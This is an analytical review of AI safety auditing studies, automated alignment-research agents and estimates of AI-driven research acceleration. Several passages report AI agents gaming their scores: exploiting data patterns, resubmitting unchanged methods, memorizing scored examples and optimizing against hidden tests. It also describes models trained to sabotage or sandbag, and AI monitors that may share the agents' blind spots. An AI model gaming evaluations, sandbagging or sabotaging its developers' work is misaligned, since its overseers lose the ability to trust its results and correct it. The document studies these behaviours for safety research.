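This way of scoring favours tools that raise many suspicions. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. On the version of AuditBench they used, agents with the add-on found the planted behaviour in 59% of runs, against 53% with the next-best tool. But when they attached it to a model that lacked the behaviours in the add-on's training examples, it tended to report them anyway. A false report in AuditBench uses up one of the agent's ten guesses, but in a company someone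 has to investigate it.

Two games with human auditors included innocent models, and they had opposite results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), auditors tried to identify which of five models hid their abilities during tests. Two did, and the opposing team had given some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had flagged one of the two guilty models and all three innocent ones, a detection rate of 50% and a precision of 25%. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they still classified only two of the five correctly.

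In the other game, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and included two they hadn't. They ran Petri on all five and gave an experienced auditor two hours to go through the results. The auditor correctly judged whether each model was a saboteur. Coin tosses would get all five right one time in 32, so this is decent evidence that the audit works on saboteurs like these. But these saboteurs were easy to catch, because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing.

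Petri's summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, including statements of intent, but it was hard to spot among thousands of transcripts in which even the models without planted flaws behaved erratically. The human auditor found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The average scores alone would have identified all three saboteurs if they had been compared with the public version of Claude, which behaved better. The auditor clearly improved on what Petri found alone, but how much Petri helped the auditor is unknown because nobody audited the same models without it.

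### Natural flaws and human auditors

A few later studies have tried auditing methods on flaws that nobody planted. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on examples of a behaviour they suspect it has, changing only a small part of the model. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should learn it more easily than one that doesn't.

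They tried this on a Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When only 5% of the adjustable parameters could change, false claims reached 64% of their level with no limit. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search hadn't found in this model. The method also picked out a Gemma model that tends to display distress after several turns of conversation.

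This is encouraging because the auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour, but she must still suspect it, and the AuditBench agent often failed at that step. Kane and colleagues also knew from earlier work which natural behaviours to expect, and they haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

Anthropic got a less encouraging result when it had AI predictors work out facts about a target model's behaviour, such as the cause of an error. Some predictors could query the model's internal activity with one of three tools, each chosen because it had helped in earlier auditing games on specially trained models. Predictors did no better with any of these tools than with the transcripts alone, across two target models and three families of predictor. Success in an auditing game evidently doesn't guarantee that a tool will help with other questions about a model.

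Studies that compare tools used by human auditors are even rarer. In *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, Mohammadzadeh, Françoise and colleagues had 60 non-experts look for gender bias in an image-captioning model. Each person had a basic interface, a tool for masking parts of an image, or a tool for filtering captions. The interface affected what people noticed and how they interpreted the model's behaviour. This finding doesn't establish whether one of the tools helps people find more of the bias, which would require an estimate of what all 60 missed.

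## AI systems that do alignment research on their own

An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human direction. Anthropic published two large studies of such agents in April and August 2026. In both, the agents tried to raise a score that a computer could calculate, and they raised it well above what human researchers had reached. Some of their methods also worked on new tests, but at least one gave no detectable benefit. Because both studies compared agents with people, rather than researchers who had the agents' help with researchers who didn't, they didn't measure how much the agents improve a safety team's work.

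### A weak teacher and a strong student

Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of the scalable oversight problem. A weak model labels training examples, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Some of the labels are wrong, so the challenge is to train the stronger model to perform better than the weak one.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), gave this problem to nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. They scored each method by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

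PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 70% right has a PGR of 0.5.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was a PGR of 0.23. The agents then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code. After 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, they reached 0.97.

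The agents had more time and freedom than the two researchers. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours between them, a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The result shows that agents can get much further than a week of expert tuning, for a sum any large laboratory can afford, but not that they would beat researchers who had the same time and freedom.

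The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made their test set a validation set, meaning data that is used to choose a method and so can't be used to test it fairly. The results on new tasks are therefore more informative than the 0.97.

### One idea that transferred and one that didn't

The researchers applied the agents' best method to two new tasks, judging whether answers to mathematics problems were right and whether programs worked. They could adjust its settings but not change the method. It reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Even the lower figure was about twice the best that people had achieved by tuning. Another of the agents' top methods reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the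 student worse than its teacher on coding. That method relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much poorer for code.

The researchers also tried a method called EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. EM Posterior had a PGR of 0.78 on the original task, lower than the 0.97 another method had reached. It estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, combines that estimate with the strong model's own preference between the two replies, and trains the strong model on the corrected labels. On Sonnet 4, the best version gained 0.5 points on a held-out test, which was within the noise.

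Wen and colleagues think the method failed because Sonnet 4's own preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They measured those preferences by making the model choose between A and B in a single word. They suspect that letting it reason first would have worked better, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Anthropic's announcement calls the idea tried on Sonnet 4 the agents' "most effective method", which doesn't match the technical post. A reader of the announcement would conclude that the 0.97 method had failed on a production model, but the technical post doesn't report trying that method at production scale.

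### Ten failures

In August, Chen and colleagues moved from one abstract problem to ten known failures. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents started with a survey of past research that four other agents had compiled. Each agent then proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours.

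Every failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had covered:

gap closed = (trained model − original model) / (perfect score − original model)

They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. A method that closes 90%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks averages 47%, but its geometric mean is 33%. A method that closes none of the gap on even one benchmark scores zero.

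Using several benchmarks was essential. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the later version of the paper, describes a team of agents that optimized for a single benchmark for prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the material a model reads). Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 2.0% on a second, but widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. Three more teams each optimized for one test of jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests to get a model to comply. Their gains didn't carry over to other tests either.

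With several benchmarks at once, the agents made progress on all ten failures. The table gives figures from Chen and colleagues, with the highest score any human idea reached on the same benchmarks. The table does not account for a separate check on the model's general abilities, which some of the human ideas failed.

| Failure | Gap closed by the agents' best method | Gap closed by the best human idea |
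|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (gaming a stand-in for the user's goal) | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | 82% | 68% |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | 57% | no ideas collected |
| Power seeking | 41% | 23% |
| Hallucination (claims that a source doesn't support) | 40% | no ideas collected |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | no ideas collected |
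| Sycophancy | 26% | 12% |

### Tests the agents hadn't seen

The researchers kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. The agents' top-scoring method did better than the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks, but some of these closely resembled the ones the agents had optimized for. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark used new games from a collection the agents were already scored on. For privacy, it was another part of a benchmark they were scored on, covering European data-protection law. The researchers also required each hidden benchmark to involve the same mechanism as the other benchmarks for that failure, so a fix for lying under pressure, for instance, didn't have to help with a model that lies because someone told it to.

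Petri, the automated auditing tool, provided a better test than the hidden benchmark because the researchers had not used its results to choose methods. They had used the benchmark scores to decide which of the leading methods to examine further. In Petri's simulated conversations, the models trained with the agents' methods behaved better than the originals for almost every failure and conversation length. The gains also held up when the researchers applied the methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. The methods transferred much better than those in the April study did at production scale, though the largest of these models had only 14 billion parameters.

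### The best of 150

Each team of agents tried about 150 methods on average, and the headline figures are the scores of the best ones. If 150 methods are equally good and each score differs from the method's true value by independent random noise, the average score will be about right, but the highest will be about 2.6 standard errors too high. For example, if the standard error is 3 points and every method really closes 50% of the gap, the top method will appear to close about 58%. Statisticians call this effect of selecting the highest score the winner's curse.

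Luck also inflates the best human idea's score, but by less. When seven ideas are equally good, the highest of their measured scores is on average about 1.35 standard errors above their true score.

The bias in the August study is probably smaller than in this example because the methods differed widely in quality. Early attempts often achieved little and later ones closed much of the gap, so a large part of each winner's lead must be genuine. Luck matters most near the top of a leaderboard, where many entries are variations on one idea with nearly the same true value.

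For two failures, Chen and colleagues ran 100 Petri audits on each of four methods from different places on the leaderboard. Petri scores here run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

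The middling deception method did as well in the audit as the winner, within the margin of error. For prompt injection, the middling method achieved a 6.2-point improvement, compared with 6.6 for the winner. The winner's curse could explain part of this. The benchmarks may also stop tracking what Petri measures once a method does reasonably well on them, or small models may not be able to become much safer in half an hour of training. Four methods per failure are too few to tell. Still, the agents' benchmark scores kept improving for many hours in which the models may have become hardly any safer.

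### What the fixes cost

A model can become safer by becoming less useful, so the researchers rejected methods that significantly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. But each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so a drop usually had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to be statistically significant. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. No single drop is statistically significant, but if the methods had no real effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times.

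The paper's wording changed in line with this evidence. The August version said that the methods worked "while preserving general capability", which the later version changed to "largely preserving". The later version also dropped "Reliably" from the original title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and added "Well-characterized". It changed the human researchers' "methods" to "one-shot methods". It no longer claims that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works, and refers instead to benchmarks and evaluations specified in advance. People choose those benchmarks, and AI judges grade some of them. The narrower title fits the evidence much better, because all ten failures already had several public tests.

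### People who got one attempt

The human baseline was 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They earned $150 an hour for up to eight hours per idea. They could use AI to find papers and write up their proposals, so this wasn't quite a comparison with people working unaided. Chen and colleagues then trained a model three times using each idea and scored the results.

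The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours for a team of five agents, or about 32 agent-hours. On jailbreaks, the team needed 14.5 hours, or about 72 agent-hours, to beat a human idea that closed only 10% of the gap. The people who proposed the seven jailbreak ideas had at most 56 hours between them and couldn't run any experiments.

The ability to resubmit probably mattered more than time. All nine human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero. Because the score is a geometric mean, a method can score zero even if it improves every benchmark but one. An agent that scored zero could look at the separate results, fix the problem and resubmit, but the human researchers could not.

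The deception results also suggest that much of the difference came from iteration. The best human idea and the agents' best method were very similar. Both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would in a neutral setting, using its own honest answers as examples. The human proposal described its training settings as starting values to tune, and the agents were able to tune theirs.

Anthropic's summary of the study makes the difference look larger than it is. For deception, it compares the agents' 85% with the researchers' 20%. The first figure is the average of the best methods from several runs, while the second is the average of all six human ideas. Comparing the best from each side gives 82% for the agents and 68% for the researchers.

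Motivation may also have mattered. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers at leading AI companies might have stronger incentives, more resources and more time. Someone paid by the hour for an idea that others will test probably has less at stake than someone working on her own project.

The agents' clearest advantage is cost. Five agents running for 48 hours cost $960 in model use, at about $4 an hour each, plus the computing for their experiments. One person's eight hours cost $1,200. Chen and colleagues present the result mainly as a case for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents searching for promising methods, and people refining what the agents find.

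### Whether agents need human ideas

Chen and colleagues also gave each of the 30 human ideas to a new run of agents as a starting point. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. All the agents had read a survey full of human ideas, so the result suggests only that one more idea from an experienced researcher added little once the agents had the published literature.

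In the April study, human direction helped. Each agent got a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as looking at the strong model's internal activity or reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human baseline. In August, giving five different human ideas to a team working on jailbreaks made its early proposals more varied, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods and the final score was no better. The newer model, the literature survey or the problem itself could explain the difference between the two results.

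*Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) describes experiments in which people directed agents that were creating benchmarks, which is less settled work than raising a score. It concludes that people still played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. This is compatible with the finding that agents can work out their own approach when they have a score to raise, because someone first has to decide what is worth scoring.

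### When the audit becomes the target

Anthropic would eventually like a model to align its more capable successor. As a first attempt, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had been through some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual process. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score across the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with full production training, closed 72%.

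The 65% and 72% are not directly comparable. Sonnet 5 was optimizing the Petri score, so 65% is the best result on the measure it was trying to raise. Production training presumably didn't target this audit, so the released model's 72% is closer to a real test result. A fair comparison would run both models through an audit that neither had been optimized for.

Anthropic says the agent's method was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production procedure, measured by the number of training examples. But the production procedure has to address far more than ten failures, and the researchers warn that the result doesn't apply to alignment overall. They also didn't check whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks. A more useful experiment for a company would be to add the 2,400 examples to its normal training and see whether the released model gets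 any safer.

In similar searches on larger open models, agents optimizing for an audit found high-scoring methods, but the resulting models also refused more harmless requests. Two teams of 12 agents each spent a week trying to lower Petri scores for ten kinds of harmful behaviour, one on a 32-billion-parameter model and the other on a 72-billion-parameter model. The average score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one. The researchers rejected the methods that increased refusals, although they scored much better. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring method reached 48 on the combined safety measure, while the best method that passed all the checks reached 22.

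Both winning methods barely passed the check on refusals. The winner's curse applies here too, because among hundreds of submissions, some that actually exceed a limit will pass through measurement error, and a search for the highest safety score will tend to select them.

### Cheating and how the researchers looked for it

Agents in both studies sometimes tried to raise their scores without improving their methods. In April, the agents exploited accidental patterns in the data and weaknesses in the scoring system. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and they disqualified the entries in which they found them. They also found that an unfamiliar test doesn't always expose a shortcut, because some of the patterns also appeared in the harder test questions.

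For the August study, the researchers stored the hidden tests where the agents couldn't read them and returned only overall scores. An AI monitor checked each method's code before it could run. Agents also had to describe every method in a short paper before seeing its result, so they couldn't invent a justification afterwards. Another monitor read the full record of each attempt, including the agent's written reasoning.

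This last check flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, a deliberate use of the winner's curse. Only one flagged attempt reached the top three for its failure, and none became a method that the researchers reported.

The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor noticed, and the paper doesn't give the monitor's detection rate. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which also confirmed the flagged cases, so the reviewer could have had the same blind spots as the agents. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

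### Later studies

No outside group appears to have directly replicated either study. The closest work is *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post by the safety organisation Arcadia Impact that describes three projects. In each, four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and submitted up to about 200 results. The researchers occasionally interrupted the agents to ask what they were trying to do, and an AI judge compared the answers with the intended goal.

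In the first project, the agents taught a model some invented concepts. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The interruptions revealed that one agent was optimizing directly against the hidden test and that another had sent in more than ten near-identical entries. In the third project, an open-ended writing task, the researcher dismissed a second run as worthless, but the same method turned up stretches of real research. People misjudged the agents' work in both directions, even after a single day's run. (An agent can lie when someone asks about its goals, so these checks could miss problems too.)

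The most successful project was the second, in which the agents tried to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. The score reached its maximum almost at once, so there was nothing left to optimize. The agents then designed harder tests and used them to find a method that worked. When the researchers repeated the run with one agent fewer, much the same thing happened. This is only one task, but it suggests that a score can limit agents as well as guide them.

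Telling agents about a hidden test may discourage them from gaming their scores. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) compares two coding agents on data about recitation of the Quran. One kept its method general even when that lowered its score. The other even memorized the examples it was being scored on, and it scored far higher. Once both agents' instructions included a paragraph about a hidden test, the memorizing stopped and the difference in scores disappeared. This doesn't always work. One commenter on Arcadia Impact's post had told Claude that only a hidden test counted, but Claude's last 13 submissions still differed only in their random seeds.

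All of this concerns research with measurable results. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the work into running experiments, making particular models safer, and conceptual research, which includes working out what to aim for and how to measure it. Anthropic's agents did the first two, after people had done the conceptual work of choosing the problems and the scores. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that the field should build many more safety tasks with numerical scores, partly so that people have more time for conceptual work. But success on such tasks is weak evidence about research that people are bad at judging, which is the main concern of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*.

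Researchers are also looking for ways to test agents on that kind of work. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, uses 92 pairs of research proposals to measure whether models prefer the ones that experienced safety researchers prefer. A model could do well on this test and still share the experts' mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from a finished research project and comparing how they continue it with what the human team did. If the project finished after the agents' training data ended, they couldn't simply remember the answer.

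## Surveys, activity logs and outside assessments of AI companies

AI companies estimate how much AI helps their researchers by surveying staff, counting the code they produce, or studying logs of their sessions with AI agents. Few would make half their researchers work without AI for months to measure the effect. The companies' estimates range from 1.4 times to 13 times, and much of that spread arises because they measure different things.

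### Three measures of uplift

In May 2026, METR distinguished three measures of uplift, which differ when AI leads people to change what they work on. Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster a person could do her pre-AI tasks with AI. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer her current tasks would take without AI. Uplift in value is how many times more her output is worth once she has changed which tasks she does.

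In METR's example, a software engineer works eight hours a day and produces four documents and four code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time a code change takes but doesn't speed up writing documents. She still spends four hours on each kind of work, so she now produces four documents and eight code changes.

uplift on old tasks = (4 × 1 + 4 × 1) / (4 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) = 8/6, or +33%

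uplift on new tasks = (4 × 1 + 8 × 1) / (4 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) = 12/8, or +50%

The uplift in value lies between these figures if she chooses her tasks well. With AI, she could finish her old day's work in six hours and spend the other two on more of the same, producing a third more. She chose a different mix, so that mix must be worth at least as much. Without AI, today's mix would take 12 hours, so she could have done two thirds of it in a day. She chose her old day's work instead, so two thirds of today's mix can't be worth more than that work, and today's output is worth at most 1.5 times as much.

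Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, set out the general result:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The three measures diverge as AI gets faster. The table below extends METR's example and calculates value as √(documents × code changes), so neither kind of work is worth much without the other.

| AI makes coding faster by | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
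|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 5 times | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.00 |
| 8 times | 1.78 | 2.83 | 4.50 |

The gap is widest for what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people take on only because AI has made them quick. Either Cunningham or Whitfill (they don't say which) began building personal apps once Claude could make a working one in a single attempt. Each app would once have taken months, so the uplift on new tasks was very large. But he had built almost none before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him.

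The order of the three measures depends on the strong assumptions that people pick their tasks to maximise a single goal, that doubling all their output doubles its value, and that they know how much AI helps with each task. METR warns that the order can reverse when these assumptions fail. People may also spend time on a tool because they expect to get better at it, and there is no standard way to divide a day into tasks.

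Suppose an auditor writes four reports and reads four logs a day, each taking an hour. AI halves the time a report takes and doesn't speed up reading logs, but she believes the opposite. So she spends seven hours reading logs and one hour writing two reports. Her uplift is 33% on her old mix of tasks but 12.5% on her new one. By the same square-root formula, the value of her work has fallen by about 6%, although AI hasn't made any task slower. This is a realistic worry, because METR's first randomized trial found that experienced developers were wrong about whether AI sped them up.

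### Asking the staff

Anthropic surveyed 130 of its staff about Claude Mythos Preview, and they typically said it made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, such a claim means Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI help if every technical employee did everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. The post considers a gain that large very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast.

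METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about how long today's tasks would take without AI. That is uplift on new tasks, the largest of the three measures when people choose their tasks well. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about speed and value separately. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on which of three ways METR asked about it.

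AI can greatly speed up someone's work without making it much more valuable. For example, an academic might spend a tenth of her week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI didn't speed up the rest of her work, her speedup for the week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times, even if nobody reads the site.

Asking about value doesn't make self-reports reliable. Two of METR's three value questions should have produced matching answers, since one asked how long the same work would take without AI and the other asked for the equivalent fraction, but the answers didn't match. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

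The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that they knew about its earlier trial and corrected for overconfidence, but they may have overcorrected, or their work may benefit less from AI.

Self-reported gains from AI at Anthropic have risen quickly. wunan, a LessWrong user, quotes a median of 2x and a mean of more than 3x for heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5. A mean that far above the median usually indicates a few very large answers. By November 2026, staff were informally reporting about 12x, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The gains probably did grow, because the models improved a great deal. But the numbers are poor evidence of how large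 the gains are, especially since each poll asked different people about different tools.

METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, since they may be less biased about the gains. It also suggests giving respondents a stake in their answers. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, but nobody had to pay. In a future survey, METR might take people's access away for a month with some probability, so that an exaggerated answer could have consequences for them.

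### Counting code

The eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, as Anthropic acknowledged, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Kwa argues that the figure still implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output. The table above shows roughly why. If coding takes half the day and becomes eight times faster, output is worth 2.8 times as much. This assumes that each line is as useful and concise as those people wrote before 2025. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, the true increase in code is fourfold, and output exactly doubles under the same formula. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the modelling and the conclusion.

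Readers commenting on Kwa's post raised a subtler problem. Suppose research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and each takes half the time. Even if writing code took no time, people could only double their other work, so they could use at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code therefore means either that research isn't so tightly constrained or that most of the extra code contributes little. One reader favoured something like the second explanation, arguing that faster coding lets a team test more product ideas, but the team finds good ones about as often as before.

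A safety team can also use the count of merged code to see how much more there is to check. If reviewers' capacity hasn't grown eightfold too, they must read a smaller share of the code or read it less carefully.

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, regards the growth in automation over 12 months as a complete change in how AI research works. The change in who does the work is large, but the 26% figure doesn't measure uplift, because Claude could lead a quarter of the projects and do them faster, slower or worse than people would have. Anthropic's own models also produced the ratings, and they may share Claude's blind spots about what counts as leading a project well.

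### Reading the logs

Logs of people's sessions with AI agents allow a more direct estimate. METR analysed 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code during January 2026. For each person and day, it calculated

time saving = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

An AI judge read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the successful parts by hand. METR estimated the time spent with AI by counting every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message. The time savings factor ranged from about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another.

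METR treats each figure as a soft upper bound on that person's real productivity gain, partly because the logs leave out work done without AI. Someone who codes for four hours with a fourfold saving and then spends four hours in meetings has an overall gain of only 2.5 times. The logs also include "Cadillac tasks", which people wouldn't have done without AI. In one sample of eight code changes, the staff member wouldn't have made three and a half of them without AI, and those accounted for 47% of the estimated manual time. If they were worthless, a fourfold saving would shrink to about 2.1 times.

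The judge's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of people's own, but they tended to be higher, and METR had only 34 self-estimates for comparison. When several staff members estimated their savings at the end of a working day, their answers were also lower than the calculated figures. These comparisons are a useful check, but they rely on the same kind of self-report that the method was supposed to replace.

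The person with the largest saving ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. Working on several tasks in parallel may therefore be a large part of the gain, and a trial in which people do one task at a time would not measure that part. However, that person may also be giving the agents less valuable work.

Two features of the method could make its results misleading for safety work. The judge counts a request as successful if the user moves on without complaint, so mistakes the user doesn't notice count as successes. METR's count of working time also leaves out any ten-minute window in which someone only reads. An auditor who spends an hour studying an agent's report before typing anything would appear to have saved that hour. A safety team could still use the method if it checked whether the findings were right instead of relying on the judge's guess about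 success.

### Outside reviews of company reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that draw on this kind of evidence, and METR has reviewed the parts about automated research. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR responded in May that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion.

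Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how staff used the model. METR considered the survey weak because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing, and because people generally struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it.

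METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. A company that reaches a correct conclusion from bad evidence may rely on the same kind of evidence later, when the risk is no longer low.

The answer was much closer by August, when Anthropic wrote in the public version of its risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported. Doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic crosses the threshold when its models improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and AI is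 plausibly the cause.

Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

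METR seems right about the wording. Nobody can measure this acceleration to within 0.03, so "not yet by a factor of 2" gave readers a firmer answer than Anthropic had. Readers learned this only because METR read the private version.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR also investigated the acceleration itself in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. The staff held roughly 15 interviews. They also saw internal data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models, according to METR as quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the analysis.

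The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. METR compared the score's rate of increase since October 2025 with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

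| Calculation | Recent progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

The 95% interval covers statistical noise in one analysis. The wider range in the next row shows how much the estimate varies with choices such as which models to include. For instance, adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

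METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't evaluate this guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it.

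The assessment is therefore much better evidence than a company's word but much weaker than a study that others can check. In its favour, METR had previously criticised Anthropic's evidence in public, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration. However, METR needs Anthropic's permission to do this work again. Instead of publishing or withholding such evidence, companies could share it confidentially. Mowshowitz thinks the US Congress should obtain the full report, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, with some figures released only as industry-wide totals.

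### From a trend to a cause

Claiming that AI caused an acceleration requires estimating how fast the company would have progressed without AI, since nobody observed that rate. An analyst can extend the old trend line, treat the gap between it and the actual scores as the acceleration, and subtract what other causes explain. The analyst then attributes the remainder to AI, but it also includes the effects of any causes the analyst missed.

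Causes other than AI could explain a company's acceleration. The company might have trained its models with more computing power, hired more researchers, discovered a better training method or started optimizing harder for the benchmarks in the index. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, but it thinks that causes other than AI played a larger part in late 2025 than they do now.

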